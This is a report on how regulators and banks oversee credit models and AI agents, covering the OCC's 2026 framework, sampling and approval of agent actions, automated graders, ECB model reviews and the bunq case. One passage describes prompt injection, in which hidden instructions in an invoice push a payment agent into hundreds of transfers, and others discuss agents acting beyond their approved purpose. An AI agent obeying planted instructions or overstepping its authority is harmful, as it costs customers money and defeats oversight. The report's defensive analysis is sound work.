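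Random samples usually miss rare, costly errors. Suppose an agent sends £50,000 to the wrong account once a day and also makes 200 small mistakes costing £5 each. The small mistakes cost £1,000 a day, and a daily sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The sample has only a 1.5% chance of including the wrong payment. On average it would take 67 days to find one, and by then the bank would have sent over £3 million to the wrong accounts.

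Checking every payment above a certain size solves this problem. If 400 of the 20,000 actions are large or hard to reverse, ten reviewers can spend ten minutes on each. The bank can also set limits in software that work even if nobody is watching. An agent that can make at most 1,000 refunds a day of up to £20 cannot give away more than £20,000 a day. Neither measure catches a serious error that looks minor, such as a wrong sentence in a message that leads a customer to miss a deadline.

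A sample of an agent's actions also covers only the version of the system in use at the time. If the supplier later changes the model, an error-free sample from before the change is weak evidence about the new version.

### The April exclusion and the OCC's framework

When the three American banking agencies replaced their model guidance in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI because, the OCC explained, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion makes some sense. One of the three components of validation in the new guidance, SR 26-2, is comparing estimates with outcomes, which is impossible when a model's output is a letter. The previous guidance had also lasted 15 years, and detailed rules for the language models of early 2026 would have become outdated much sooner.

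The agencies still expected banks to manage these systems, using existing risk practices to inform the controls. They also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, announced in the same bulletin as the new guidance (OCC, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged in May that supervisors should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". The opinion piece in American Banker, which criticises the agencies for leaving agents to the banks, cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a very low base. The report also found that standard insurance policies left significant gaps.

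On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order made "super intelligence" the federal government's term for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the title does not refer specifically to machines cleverer than people. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC prepared the document with help from AI.

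The framework is a resource for the OCC's examiners and creates no requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may use it to decide what to ask, but a bank's departure from it is not by itself grounds for a formal finding, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and foreign banks' federal branches. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a separate framework for state examiners in September 2026.

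The OCC (2026) divides its text into 16 components under six pillars. The last column below gives examples for a hypothetical bank whose agent refunds fees.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | At the bank with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Refund fees of up to $20 and nothing else |
| Risk | What happens if it gets something wrong | Small losses that staff can usually reverse |
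| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Payment software rejects any refund above $20 |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named manager in customer service |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and repairs failures | An hourly cap, and staff who can take over |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testers try to trick the agent into a $200 refund |

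A purpose statement matters more for an AI agent than for a credit score. The OCC suggests that banks state an agent's boundaries in testable terms, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). For example, a bank can test "never refunds more than $20" but not "helps customers with fees." The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This is a good rule because an agent that exceeds its authority and happens to be right may be wrong the next time.

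### Four tiers, and when human review counts

The OCC's supervisory framework for AI and autonomous agents in banking has four illustrative risk tiers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners consider seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the sensitivity of the data, and the system's autonomy, explainability and origin. The framework sets no compulsory formula for combining them.

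Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1, the highest, covers critical uses in which the system has significant autonomy. The OCC's examples include real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that agents send to customers in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

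Technical sophistication does not determine the tier. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would not count the rules-based agent as a model. An agent's tier can also change while the model stays the same, for instance if the bank gives a drafting tool permission to send its own emails.

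Suppose the hypothetical lender were a national bank that used a language model to read applications and recommend decisions. If underwriters decided each case, this would probably be a Tier 2 use. If they accepted every recommendation without reading the file, the system would in effect be making credit decisions by itself, which is a Tier 1 use. A bank therefore has a reason to overstate how active its reviewers are. Crowell & Moring suggests that banks whose assessments depend on human oversight may have to document that oversight with records of approvals and interventions.

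The OCC treats human review as substantive when the reviewer has the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt an action. Greenberg Traurig reports that, in the OCC's view, high volumes of approvals can undermine oversight, as can monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene. Capacity is the important addition to older ideas of effective challenge. A reviewer with 13 seconds per payment may fail this test despite having the expertise and full authority to reject it. The OCC sets no minimum time, so examiners will have to judge how much is enough. A bank could reasonably argue that 13 seconds is enough for a £5 refund.

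The framework's approach to monitoring also takes account of the weakness of random samples. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. For agents, the framework includes rate limits, circuit breakers that stop activity automatically when a threshold is passed, and tested ways of reverting to another process. If an agent makes a mistake that affects customers, the bank may also need to identify everyone affected, work out what each person lost, and have someone independent confirm that it has put things right. Wells Fargo's revised count of the borrowers its tool had refused shows how hard it can be to identify everyone affected without good records.

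The framework's main weakness is that it contains few firm commitments. Mayer Brown observes that the OCC mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. This leaves room for judgement in a field that changes every few months, and the OCC expects to update the text. But two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same agent, and a bank that wants a clear answer before launch will not find one in the framework.

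### Should people approve each action?

Firms have told British regulators that two traditional forms of oversight do not suit generative models and AI agents. Some participants at the Bank of England's roundtables objected to tracing inputs to outputs, and firms there and in the AI Consortium questioned whether a person can usefully approve each action.

Ranking the words in a customer's message by how much they influenced a language model's reply shows little about whether the reply is true. A validator learns more by checking each statement in the reply against the bank's price list. But testing cannot replace explanations for declined applicants who are entitled to reasons, and a language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. If a lender cannot establish the real reason, it should keep the language model out of the decision and use it, at most,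 to extract facts from documents for a model it can explain.

The firms have some support from officials on approval. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than human approval. Firms have an interest in this conclusion because reviewers are expensive, but the arithmetic and the findings on automation bias also support it.

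There are still strong arguments for having a person approve an agent's actions in advance. Sampling finds errors after they have happened, which is too late to recover a payment if a fraudster has already withdrawn the money. Approval also limits how fast an agent can do damage. In a prompt injection attack, a criminal hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an invoice. One such invoice could trigger hundreds of payments in minutes if the agent can pay by itself. Reviewers who must approve each payment may notice repeated requests to pay the same unknown company, even if they are not reading closely.

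American supervisors also still support human approval. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the OCC supported banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, with human oversight embedded in workflows, in a spring 2026 report. National Law Review lists human approval for consequential decisions among the controls for banks to consider under the November framework.

Most of this disagreement goes away once banks treat actions differently according to their consequences. The Business Times piece suggests that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. It also says that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. Singapore's financial supervisor has published more detailed guidance on how firms authorise and record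 agents' actions and when those actions are passed to a person.

A bank can measure how well its reviewers check an AI agent's actions by planting bad actions in the approval queue. If reviewers see 400 requests a day, staff could add eight that should be rejected, such as a payment to an account whose name doesn't match the invoice. After 25 working days, reviewers have seen 200 planted errors. If they caught 180, the bank has good evidence for keeping the checkpoint. If they caught 30, it should redesign the screen, give reviewers more time or replace approval with an automatic limit. The planted errors also give reviewers a reason to keep looking, since real errors may be weeks apart. The bank has to make sure its systems block the planted actions even if a reviewer approves them.

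### Automated graders that people calibrate

People can read only a small share of what a chatbot writes, so banks increasingly use another language model to grade the replies. The OCC includes this method, known as "LLM-as-a-judge", among the forms of testing that examiners may consider. The grader can mark every reply overnight, but it also makes mistakes, and its marks are useful only if the bank knows how they compare with human judgement.

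Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies a week. Experts mark a random 500 of them and find 50 faulty. An automated grader marks the same 500 without seeing the experts' verdicts, and flags 40 of the 50 faulty replies and 27 of the 450 good ones. It catches 80% of the faulty replies and wrongly flags 6% of the good ones.

The following week the grader flags 1,300 of 10,000 replies, or 13%. Some of those are false alarms, and the grader has missed some faults. Subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives (13% − 6%) ÷ (80% − 6%), or about 9.5%, which is roughly 950 faulty replies. This result is sensitive to the false alarm rate, which was estimated from only 450 good replies. If the true rate were 4%, the result would be 11.8%, and at 8% it would be 6.9%. Having experts mark more replies would narrow this range, but running the grader more often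 would not.

In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), Agus Sudjianto and colleagues proposed a way for banks to test systems that find passages in a firm's own documents and write answers from them. Their method generates test questions across the topics in the documents, so that it tests obscure topics as well as popular ones. It then represents the meaning of each question, answer and source passage as a list of numbers, and uses these lists to measure how closely an answer matches the question and the passages. People grade a sample of the answers, and the researchers use those grades to turn the scores into estimated chances that a person would approve.

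Their method also uses conformal prediction, a way of setting a cutoff with a known error rate. For example, a bank could collect 199 answers that experts judged wrong and rank them by the grader's score, from lowest to highest. If it automatically accepts only new answers that score above the 190th and sends the rest to a person, a new wrong answer has at most a 5% chance of being accepted automatically. This guarantee holds on average across wrong answers, and only while new answers resemble the old ones, so the bank has to collect new grades whenever the supplier updates the chatbot or the grader.

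Errors in the experts' marking also carry over into calibration. If the experts don't know that a fee changed last month, the bank will come to trust a grader that accepts the old fee. If the chatbot and grader run on the same language model, they may also make the same mistakes in ways that a small sample marked by people doesn't reveal. Using a different supplier's model as the grader probably reduces this risk, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

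### AI agents that do validation work

Banks can also use agents to check models. In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (2025), Izunna Okpala and colleagues at the card company Discover describe two teams of agents they built. The first team explored the data, prepared the inputs, trained and evaluated the model, and wrote the documentation. The second validated the model by checking whether the documentation met requirements, rebuilding the model, assessing its conceptual soundness and analysing its outcomes. Each team had an agent that judged the others' work, and people could step in. The researchers tested the teams on data about card fraud, card approvals and portfolio credit risk.

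These experiments support the claim that agents can carry out the steps of a validation. A bank can test separately whether they find the faults that matter by having validators plant faults in old models. Suppose the agents find 14 of 20 planted faults but also report 30 harmless problems. If a person needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false report, that adds ten hours of work. The agents are still worth using if they save a week, but not if a short program could have rerun the code and compared the figures.

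Validation is harder to keep independent if developers use a language model to write a credit model's code and validators use the same one to review it, because the language model may miss its own mistakes. It might use an income field that staff corrected after borrowers missed a payment, then fail to flag it in review because the field's name doesn't indicate a problem. A human validator who has worked in collections would be more likely to ask when staff fill in the field.

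For now, agents seem most useful for work that validators can easily check, such as rebuilding a model from its documentation, tracing inputs to original records and searching for groups of borrowers for whom the model performs poorly. That would leave validators more time to question the model's purpose and argue with the business head about the launch date. But managers might cut the validators instead, and then nobody would have the experience to notice what the agents missed.

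## How firms show regulators that a model can be trusted

The lender's validators, monitoring staff and underwriters all produce evidence about its credit model. The lender keeps that evidence in a model file, with names and dates, so that a supervisor who asks about the model can find it in one place. The file holds the model's full record, in addition to its short entry in the inventory.

### The lender's model file

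A year after launch, the file might look like this.

| Entry | What the lender records |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the chance of default within 12 months on one-year personal loans. Not for small-business or five-year loans |
| Data | Loans from 2022 and 2023 for training and from 2025 for testing, with a count of the people left out and why |
| Tests | Ranking and calibration on the 2025 loans, every setting the developers tried, and how often anyone ran the final test |
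| Validation report | The challenger model's results, one serious fault, and a recommendation to approve with limits |
| Known limits | No recession in the data, and no outcomes for people the old scorecard declined |
| Overrides | 600 approvals against the model's advice and 60 defaults, grouped by the underwriters' reasons |
| Monitoring | First backtest: 125 defaults against a predicted 100 |
| Changes | Date, author, approver and reason for each new version |
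| Open problems | Estimates too low for applicants from the price comparison site, with an owner and a deadline |

The model's serious fault was that it underestimated default risk for people with short credit histories. The committee approved the model on condition that engineers multiply this group's estimates by 1.8, and the file names the engineer who built the correction into the live software. A year later, 65 of 1,000 borrowers with corrected estimates had defaulted, compared with a predicted 60. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 7.5, so the correction seems to work, though the true default rate could still be as high as 8%. The committee kept the correction and asked the developers for a better model.

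This unfavourable entry is probably the most persuasive one in the file, because it gives a supervisor much more to check than a page of passed tests does. The supervisor can ask the validator how she found the fault, the engineer how he tested the correction, and the monitoring team how they counted the defaults.

The lender also needs records of individual decisions. If the supervisor picks an applicant whom the lender declined in March, staff should be able to produce the version of the model used for that decision, the inputs it received, its estimate and any override. If the system keeps only the latest version of the model and the applicant's latest income figure, staff cannot reconstruct the decision.

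Supervisors cannot read every file, so they come to rely on a firm's models in four ways: approving them before use, examining the firm, making a named manager accountable, and observing a trial.

### Permission before use

A euro area bank that wants to use an internal ratings-based model applies to the ECB, whose investigators examine the model before the ECB decides. Permission often comes with conditions. A "limitation" restricts the model immediately, for example by barring its use for one type of loan or raising its estimates. An "obligation" sets a deadline for fixing a fault. The ECB can withdraw its permission if the bank breaches a limitation or misses the deadline for an obligation. After granting permission, the ECB monitors the model and may investigate it again (ECB, 2021).

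Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB rechecked models that banks already had permission to use. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (ECB, 2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which held over 85% of the total assets of the banks the ECB supervises directly. Investigators recorded more than 5,800 faults and rated about 30% of them severe.

| Models | What investigators checked | Investigations with a severe finding |
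|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | Chance of default | 67% |
| Loans to households and small firms | Share of a loan lost after default | 95% |
| Loans to larger companies and financial institutions | Both estimates | 96% |
| Trading portfolios | Value-at-risk method | About 60% |
| Contracts with trading partners who may default | Validation and governance | 60% |

The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, 74% of which contained at least one limitation. The limitations and the model changes the ECB approved raised the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and other assets, counted more heavily the riskier they are, and they determine how much capital the bank needs. At a capital requirement of 10%, the increase would require another €27.5 billion in capital. The ratio of the banks' highest-quality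 capital to their risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points on average.

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models if they fixed the faults by its deadlines. Supervisors had already approved every one of these models, yet many still set capital too low. Approval was therefore a poor guarantee that a model was sound, but the system also included a second review, which required banks to correct the faults.

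The percentages exaggerate how bad an average model was, because the ECB chose credit models partly for the amount of lending they covered and partly because they seemed to perform poorly. The ECB also attributes some findings to differences in how national supervisors read the same rules, and others to rules that were still in draft. The increase in risk-weighted assets is harder to dismiss because it measures how the corrections changed the banks' capital requirements.

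Banks had 12 to 18 months to meet more than 40% of the obligations, and longer for about a third. Without the limitations, they would have gone on holding too little capital while they rebuilt their models.

The ECB has since loosened its control over model changes. Until 1 October 2026, a bank needed approval before using a credit risk model with a material change, and sometimes had to run the old and new models side by side while it waited. Now a bank can use the changed model shortly after applying, and the ECB assesses it afterwards, with safeguards, according to Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes*. In a parallel reform, the EBA (2026) significantly reduced the number of changes that count as material.

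Suppose a bank's old model produces risk-weighted assets of €10 billion and its new one €9 billion. Under the faster route for internal ratings-based (IRB) model changes, the bank must count at least 98% of the old figure, or €9.8 billion, until the ECB has reviewed the change on site, and in some cases it must count at least 100% (*Less and faster IRB model changes*, by the consultancy Advisori). The bank therefore gains little by rushing in a model that makes its assets look less risky. Advisori adds that the bank's validators, internal auditors and model risk staff must formally sign off the change first.

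There is a good case for the reform. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in the previous year, and banks' applications for model approvals or material changes triggered around 90% of them, according to CeFPro Connect. A neglected model that nobody proposed to change could therefore wait years for an investigation. However, the ECB now depends more on banks' own validation functions, which accounted for many of the weaknesses found in the 2021 review.

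### Routine examinations

Most lending models need no advance permission, so supervisors see them only when they examine the bank. By July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, which relays Reuters' reporting. Besides asking about kill switches, examiners wanted to know:

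- which employees may step in when a system fails, and what the documented backup plan is
- whether suppliers, and the suppliers' own subcontractors, meet standards like the bank's
- how the bank would separate itself from a supplier whose system an attacker had compromised
- whether AI tools use or infer information they have no authority to touch.

By October examiners were asking more specific questions: whether banks used Chinese-developed models, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could trace and audit an agent's decisions (Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026)). Banks of all sizes received such questions. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do. This account comes from unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

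A bank can answer most of these questions with either a policy or a record, but a record is much better evidence. Suppose an examiner asks whether the bank can switch off its credit model. The bank could cite a policy that allows 15 minutes for this. Or it could produce a record showing that a manager switched off the model at 10:00 one morning in May, and that the old scorecard took over at 10:25 because the employee on duty lacked a password. The bank missed its target, but the examiner now knows that the switch works because someone has used it.

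According to FedScoop, the FDIC has asked how its IT examiners can tell properly controlled experiments from unsafe adoption. A bank can make this easier by writing down the limits of an experiment before it starts, so that it can't choose them to fit the results. For example, it might try an AI agent on 500 customers for six weeks and stop if more than five of them receive a wrong refund.

### A named manager and a yearly self-assessment

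The UK's SS1/23 relies more on self-assessment. Banks assess themselves against its principles at least once a year, write plans to fix any gaps, and keep the board informed of progress. The senior manager responsible for model risk must make sure that staff carry out the plans. According to JD Supra, the PRA does not expect banks to send it these documents routinely, but banks must be able to provide them on request.

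Self-assessment takes the supervisor little work, but the PRA has to judge how honest each bank has been. If a bank rates its validation as fully compliant three years in a row, the PRA learns almost nothing. It learns more if a bank reports that validation is overdue for 12 of its 60 models, that two of the 12 are used to decide on loans, and that it has capped the size of those loans until it hires more staff. The PRA can check each of these statements, and can see a year later whether the number of overdue models has fallen or risen.

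Personal accountability gives the manager a reason to record known gaps, because she will have to explain any that she left out if the PRA finds them. But a written list could also count against her after a failure, which gives her a reason to keep the wording vague. The PRA could reduce this incentive to be vague by treating a gap that a manager reported and was fixing more leniently than one its own staff discovered.

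In April 2026 Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) notes that AI is among the PRA's supervisory priorities for the year, and that the PRA discussed validation, monitoring and explainability with the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms. The letter lists many meetings, surveys and working groups, but it doesn't say how many self-assessments the PRA has read or what they contained. That information would have answered the committee better.

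The FCA will similarly expect a firm to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it, according to Mondaq. One of its officials also said in October that firms must report significant AI failures and near-misses, The Paypers reports. Near-miss reports would be a useful check on self-assessments, because a bank that claims excellent monitoring but never reports a near-miss is probably not looking for them.

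### Supervised trials

In AI Live Testing, the FCA works with firms while they try out AI systems. Its technical partner is Advai, a company that tests such systems. The first group of seven included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit. The second group of eight, which includes Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026 (FCA (2026)). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups. The second group's projects include credit score insights for consumers, payments by AI agents, and money laundering detection.

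A trial should give a regulator better evidence than documentation can, because the regulator can see how a system performs with real customers and how staff respond when something goes wrong. The firm also gets advice early, before mistakes become expensive.

The FCA has not yet published results for individual trials. The FCA (2025) committed to an evaluation report after about a year of testing, and now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027. Its October examples of good and poor practice draw partly on the trials, but they don't show how many systems had faults, or how many firms changed or abandoned a system as a result. Those are the numbers to look for in the evaluation. If all 15 projects go ahead unchanged, either the firms chose their safest ideas or the testing was not rigorous enough.

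Firms also volunteer for these trials and can expect attention from the regulator's experts during them. A system that works well then may do worse two years later, when the project team has left. If a lender needs 12 months to find out whether its model judged borrowers correctly, it cannot learn much about the model's accuracy from a shorter trial.

### Explanations for a customer, a validator and a supervisor

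Each of these readers needs a different explanation of the same decision. An example is the applicant from the earlier Shapley calculation, whose two missed payments and debts of 45% of income led to an estimate of 16%.

An American lender that declines a loan applicant must send an adverse action notice with its main reasons. According to *Explaining the unexplainable*, an opinion piece in InvestmentNews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned lenders that these must be "specific and accurate reasons", even when they use a complex AI system. The warning is guidance, but credit law requires lenders to give reasons. For example, "You missed two payments in the past year" would be specific, while "Your score was too low" would not.

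The applicant will probably also want to know what to do next. For ordinary customers, *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors, suggests counterfactuals. These describe a small change that would have led to a different decision. Here, the model would have estimated 6% without the missed payments, and the lender would have approved the loan. Cutting the debt to 20% of income would only have lowered the estimate to 8%, the break-even rate. If the notice mentioned only debt, the applicant could spend a year repaying loans and then be refused again. The missed payments are the more useful reason to give, even though the applicant can only wait.

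To understand how the lender produced the reasons, a validator needs the reference applicant, the tool and its settings, the results of rerunning the tool, and the comparison with randomly chosen inputs.

A supervisor cares more about the pattern of decisions across applicants than about any one applicant. Useful evidence would include which inputs matter most across all applicants, why the lender chose a complex model, and how that model compares with a simpler one. The supervisor could also pick 100 refusal notices at random and have the lender recalculate the reasons in front of an examiner. Handing over all 500 decision trees would be complete but useless, since research cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggests that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

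Most existing rules make no distinction between these audiences. As a result, Lewis Silkin reports, the FCA has seen some firms give customers technical explanations they could not understand, and others explain how a model worked without demonstrating good outcomes. A member of the UK's AI Consortium suggested in June that AI developers and the firms that deploy their models need separate playbooks (AI Consortium). This makes sense because a bank that bought a model can describe how it behaves on the bank's customers but often cannot explain how the supplier trained it.

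Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that when models are rated by risk, a model that nobody can explain gets a higher rating and so faces stricter demands to explain it. They suggest that regulators could sometimes waive part of the explanation requirement if a model falls only slightly short of it and performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers, and would be ready to stop using the model quickly. For capital models, they propose allowing complex methods only for some kinds of lending, or with a stricter minimum on the resulting capital requirement.

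The proposal suits fraud detection better than lending, because loan applicants would still have a right to be told the reasons for a decision even if a bank supervisor granted a waiver. Few credit models would qualify anyway, since boosted trees often perform only slightly better than simpler models.

### The bunq case

bunq is a Dutch online bank that handles all its payments through an app. Dutch law on money laundering requires banks to establish the purpose of each customer relationship. Most banks would ask the customer. bunq gave each new customer a standard profile that it had built from customer data with the help of AI. A typical profile covered people aged 18 to 60 who made up to 150 payments a month and held no more than €10,000, and bunq could then look for behaviour that didn't fit.

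The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), objected that giving every customer the same profile did not amount to investigating them, and in 2019 it instructed bunq to change its approach. bunq challenged the instruction in court. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that the law requires banks to investigate customers but does not prescribe how, so bunq could establish the purpose of a customer relationship from its profiles and monitor payments against them (Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*).

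The tribunal did agree with DNB that bunq had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from and that its checks on politically exposed persons, such as ministers and their relatives, were inadequate. In its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), the central bank acknowledged that the tribunal had found too little evidence for some of its other accusations, and promised to consider what this meant for its supervision.

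Supporters of data-driven checks often cite the ruling, which helps them because a supervisor who dislikes a new method has to show which legal duty the bank is failing to meet. The tribunal found the method lawful, but it did not decide whether the method catches criminals. A launderer who moves €9,000 in 100 payments a month fits the standard profile and could go undetected.

In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failing to follow up warning signs in four high-risk customer files between January 2021 and May 2022. The monitoring system had raised alerts, but staff had not investigated them in enough depth. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq could not show why it had reported some transactions to the authorities and not similar ones. bunq's objection to the fine was still pending in August 2025. A bank that records each alert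 and the analyst's reason for closing it can at least explain why it did not report a transaction.

### What weakens the evidence

Some of the documents firms give supervisors exist only to satisfy them. After the ECB's review, obligations often required banks to document and justify their choices better, mainly where the rules let them design their own approach. That was reasonable, but a bank can meet such an obligation by adding 40 pages of documentation without changing its model. The date of a document is a good test of its purpose. If staff wrote the reasons for choosing a 12-month default window in the week before an inspection, the document records what they think a supervisor wants to read.

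Classifying too many systems as high risk makes this worse. Members of the AI Consortium said in June that generative systems often end up in the high-risk category under SS1/23. If a tool that summarises meetings needs the same paperwork as a credit model, the people who write the files will start copying text from one file to the next.

Firms can also disclose selectively without lying. Suppose a bank has 30 important model files, and six have serious gaps. If the bank chooses five to show its supervisor, it can leave out all six. If the supervisor picks five at random, there is a 70% chance that at least one has gaps, and with ten files the chance is 93%. Supervisors should always choose the files themselves, which takes no technical skill.

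Interpreting the files takes skill. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that only 24% of the financial authorities that responded collect data on the industry's use of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Two in ten authorities described their own adoption of AI as advanced, less than half the rate among firms, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Their low adoption matters less than the lack of data, because a supervisor doesn't need to run advanced AI to check a backtest. But an authority that doesn't know which firms use which models cannot decide where to send the few experts it has.

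Even experts lack agreed standards. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, Nassr and Mueller (2026) report that many find it hard to explain how a human in the loop should work in practice, and that others struggle to set thresholds for fairness. An examiner who has no threshold will tend to ask whether the firm has one and accept whatever threshold the firm has set.

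International banks also face conflicting demands. A bank with offices in Tokyo and Dubai might buy a credit score from a supplier that keeps the method secret. Japan's principles accept that the bank may have to validate the score with the best information available. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, the bank must treat a bought model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose, so the documentation that would support approving the score in Tokyo would support refusing it in Dubai.

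Firms at the US Treasury's roundtables in spring 2026 asked for clearer and more harmonised rules (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026)). The Financial Stability Board has published 12 sound practices for adopting AI, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a menu that boards can use as a reference point. A common baseline would save a lot of duplicated paperwork. But harmonisation tends to favour the laxer rules, and a stricter country's rules sometimes benefit other countries too. If a supplier has to reveal its method to keep its customers in Dubai, its customers in Tokyo can ask for the same information.

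### Arguments for and against outside assurance

Firms could hire independent specialists to test their models and give the results to supervisors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues include third-party tests among their safeguards for models that are hard to explain, and the FCA already relies on Advai in its trials. In June 2026 the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, launched TrustX for Finance, a scheme that sorts AI agents by how much they can do without people, matches controls to the risk, and produces evidence for approval and regulatory review (Responsible AI Institute, 2026). The announcement contains plans but no results.

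The case for outside assurance is strongest for models that banks buy from suppliers. If 40 banks use the same fraud model and each spends 200 hours testing it, they spend 8,000 hours in all. If one specialist instead spent 1,000 hours on a much deeper test, and each bank then spent 50 hours checking the model on its own customers, the total would be 3,000 hours. A supplier that refuses to show its code to 40 customers might show it to one assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Small lenders would gain most, because they struggle to hire even one good validator.

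The main objection to outside assessment is that the bank pays for and chooses its assessor. An assessor who fails too many models will lose business to one who fails fewer, and a bank can shop around until it gets the answer it wants. Banks lead the TrustX working group, which will help it stay practical but won't make it strict. Assessors also have no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct, so two honest assessors could test the same model and disagree.

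A certificate can also replace judgement inside the firm. Most firms in the Bank of England's latest survey already relied on suppliers' word for their most important bought systems, and an official-looking certificate would make it easier to do so without running their own checks. The assessor tests one version of a model for one purpose, without knowing the underwriters who will use the estimates, and its report goes out of date when the supplier next updates the software.

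These objections are weaker if the bank pays but the supervisor picks the assessor, sets the scope and receives the report directly, because the assessor then has little reason to please the bank. For shared models, supervisors could also require the supplier to notify the assessor of every update, and treat the report as expired until somebody has rerun the tests. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own customers, because a fraud model that works well at most banks may fail at one whose customers mostly send money abroad.
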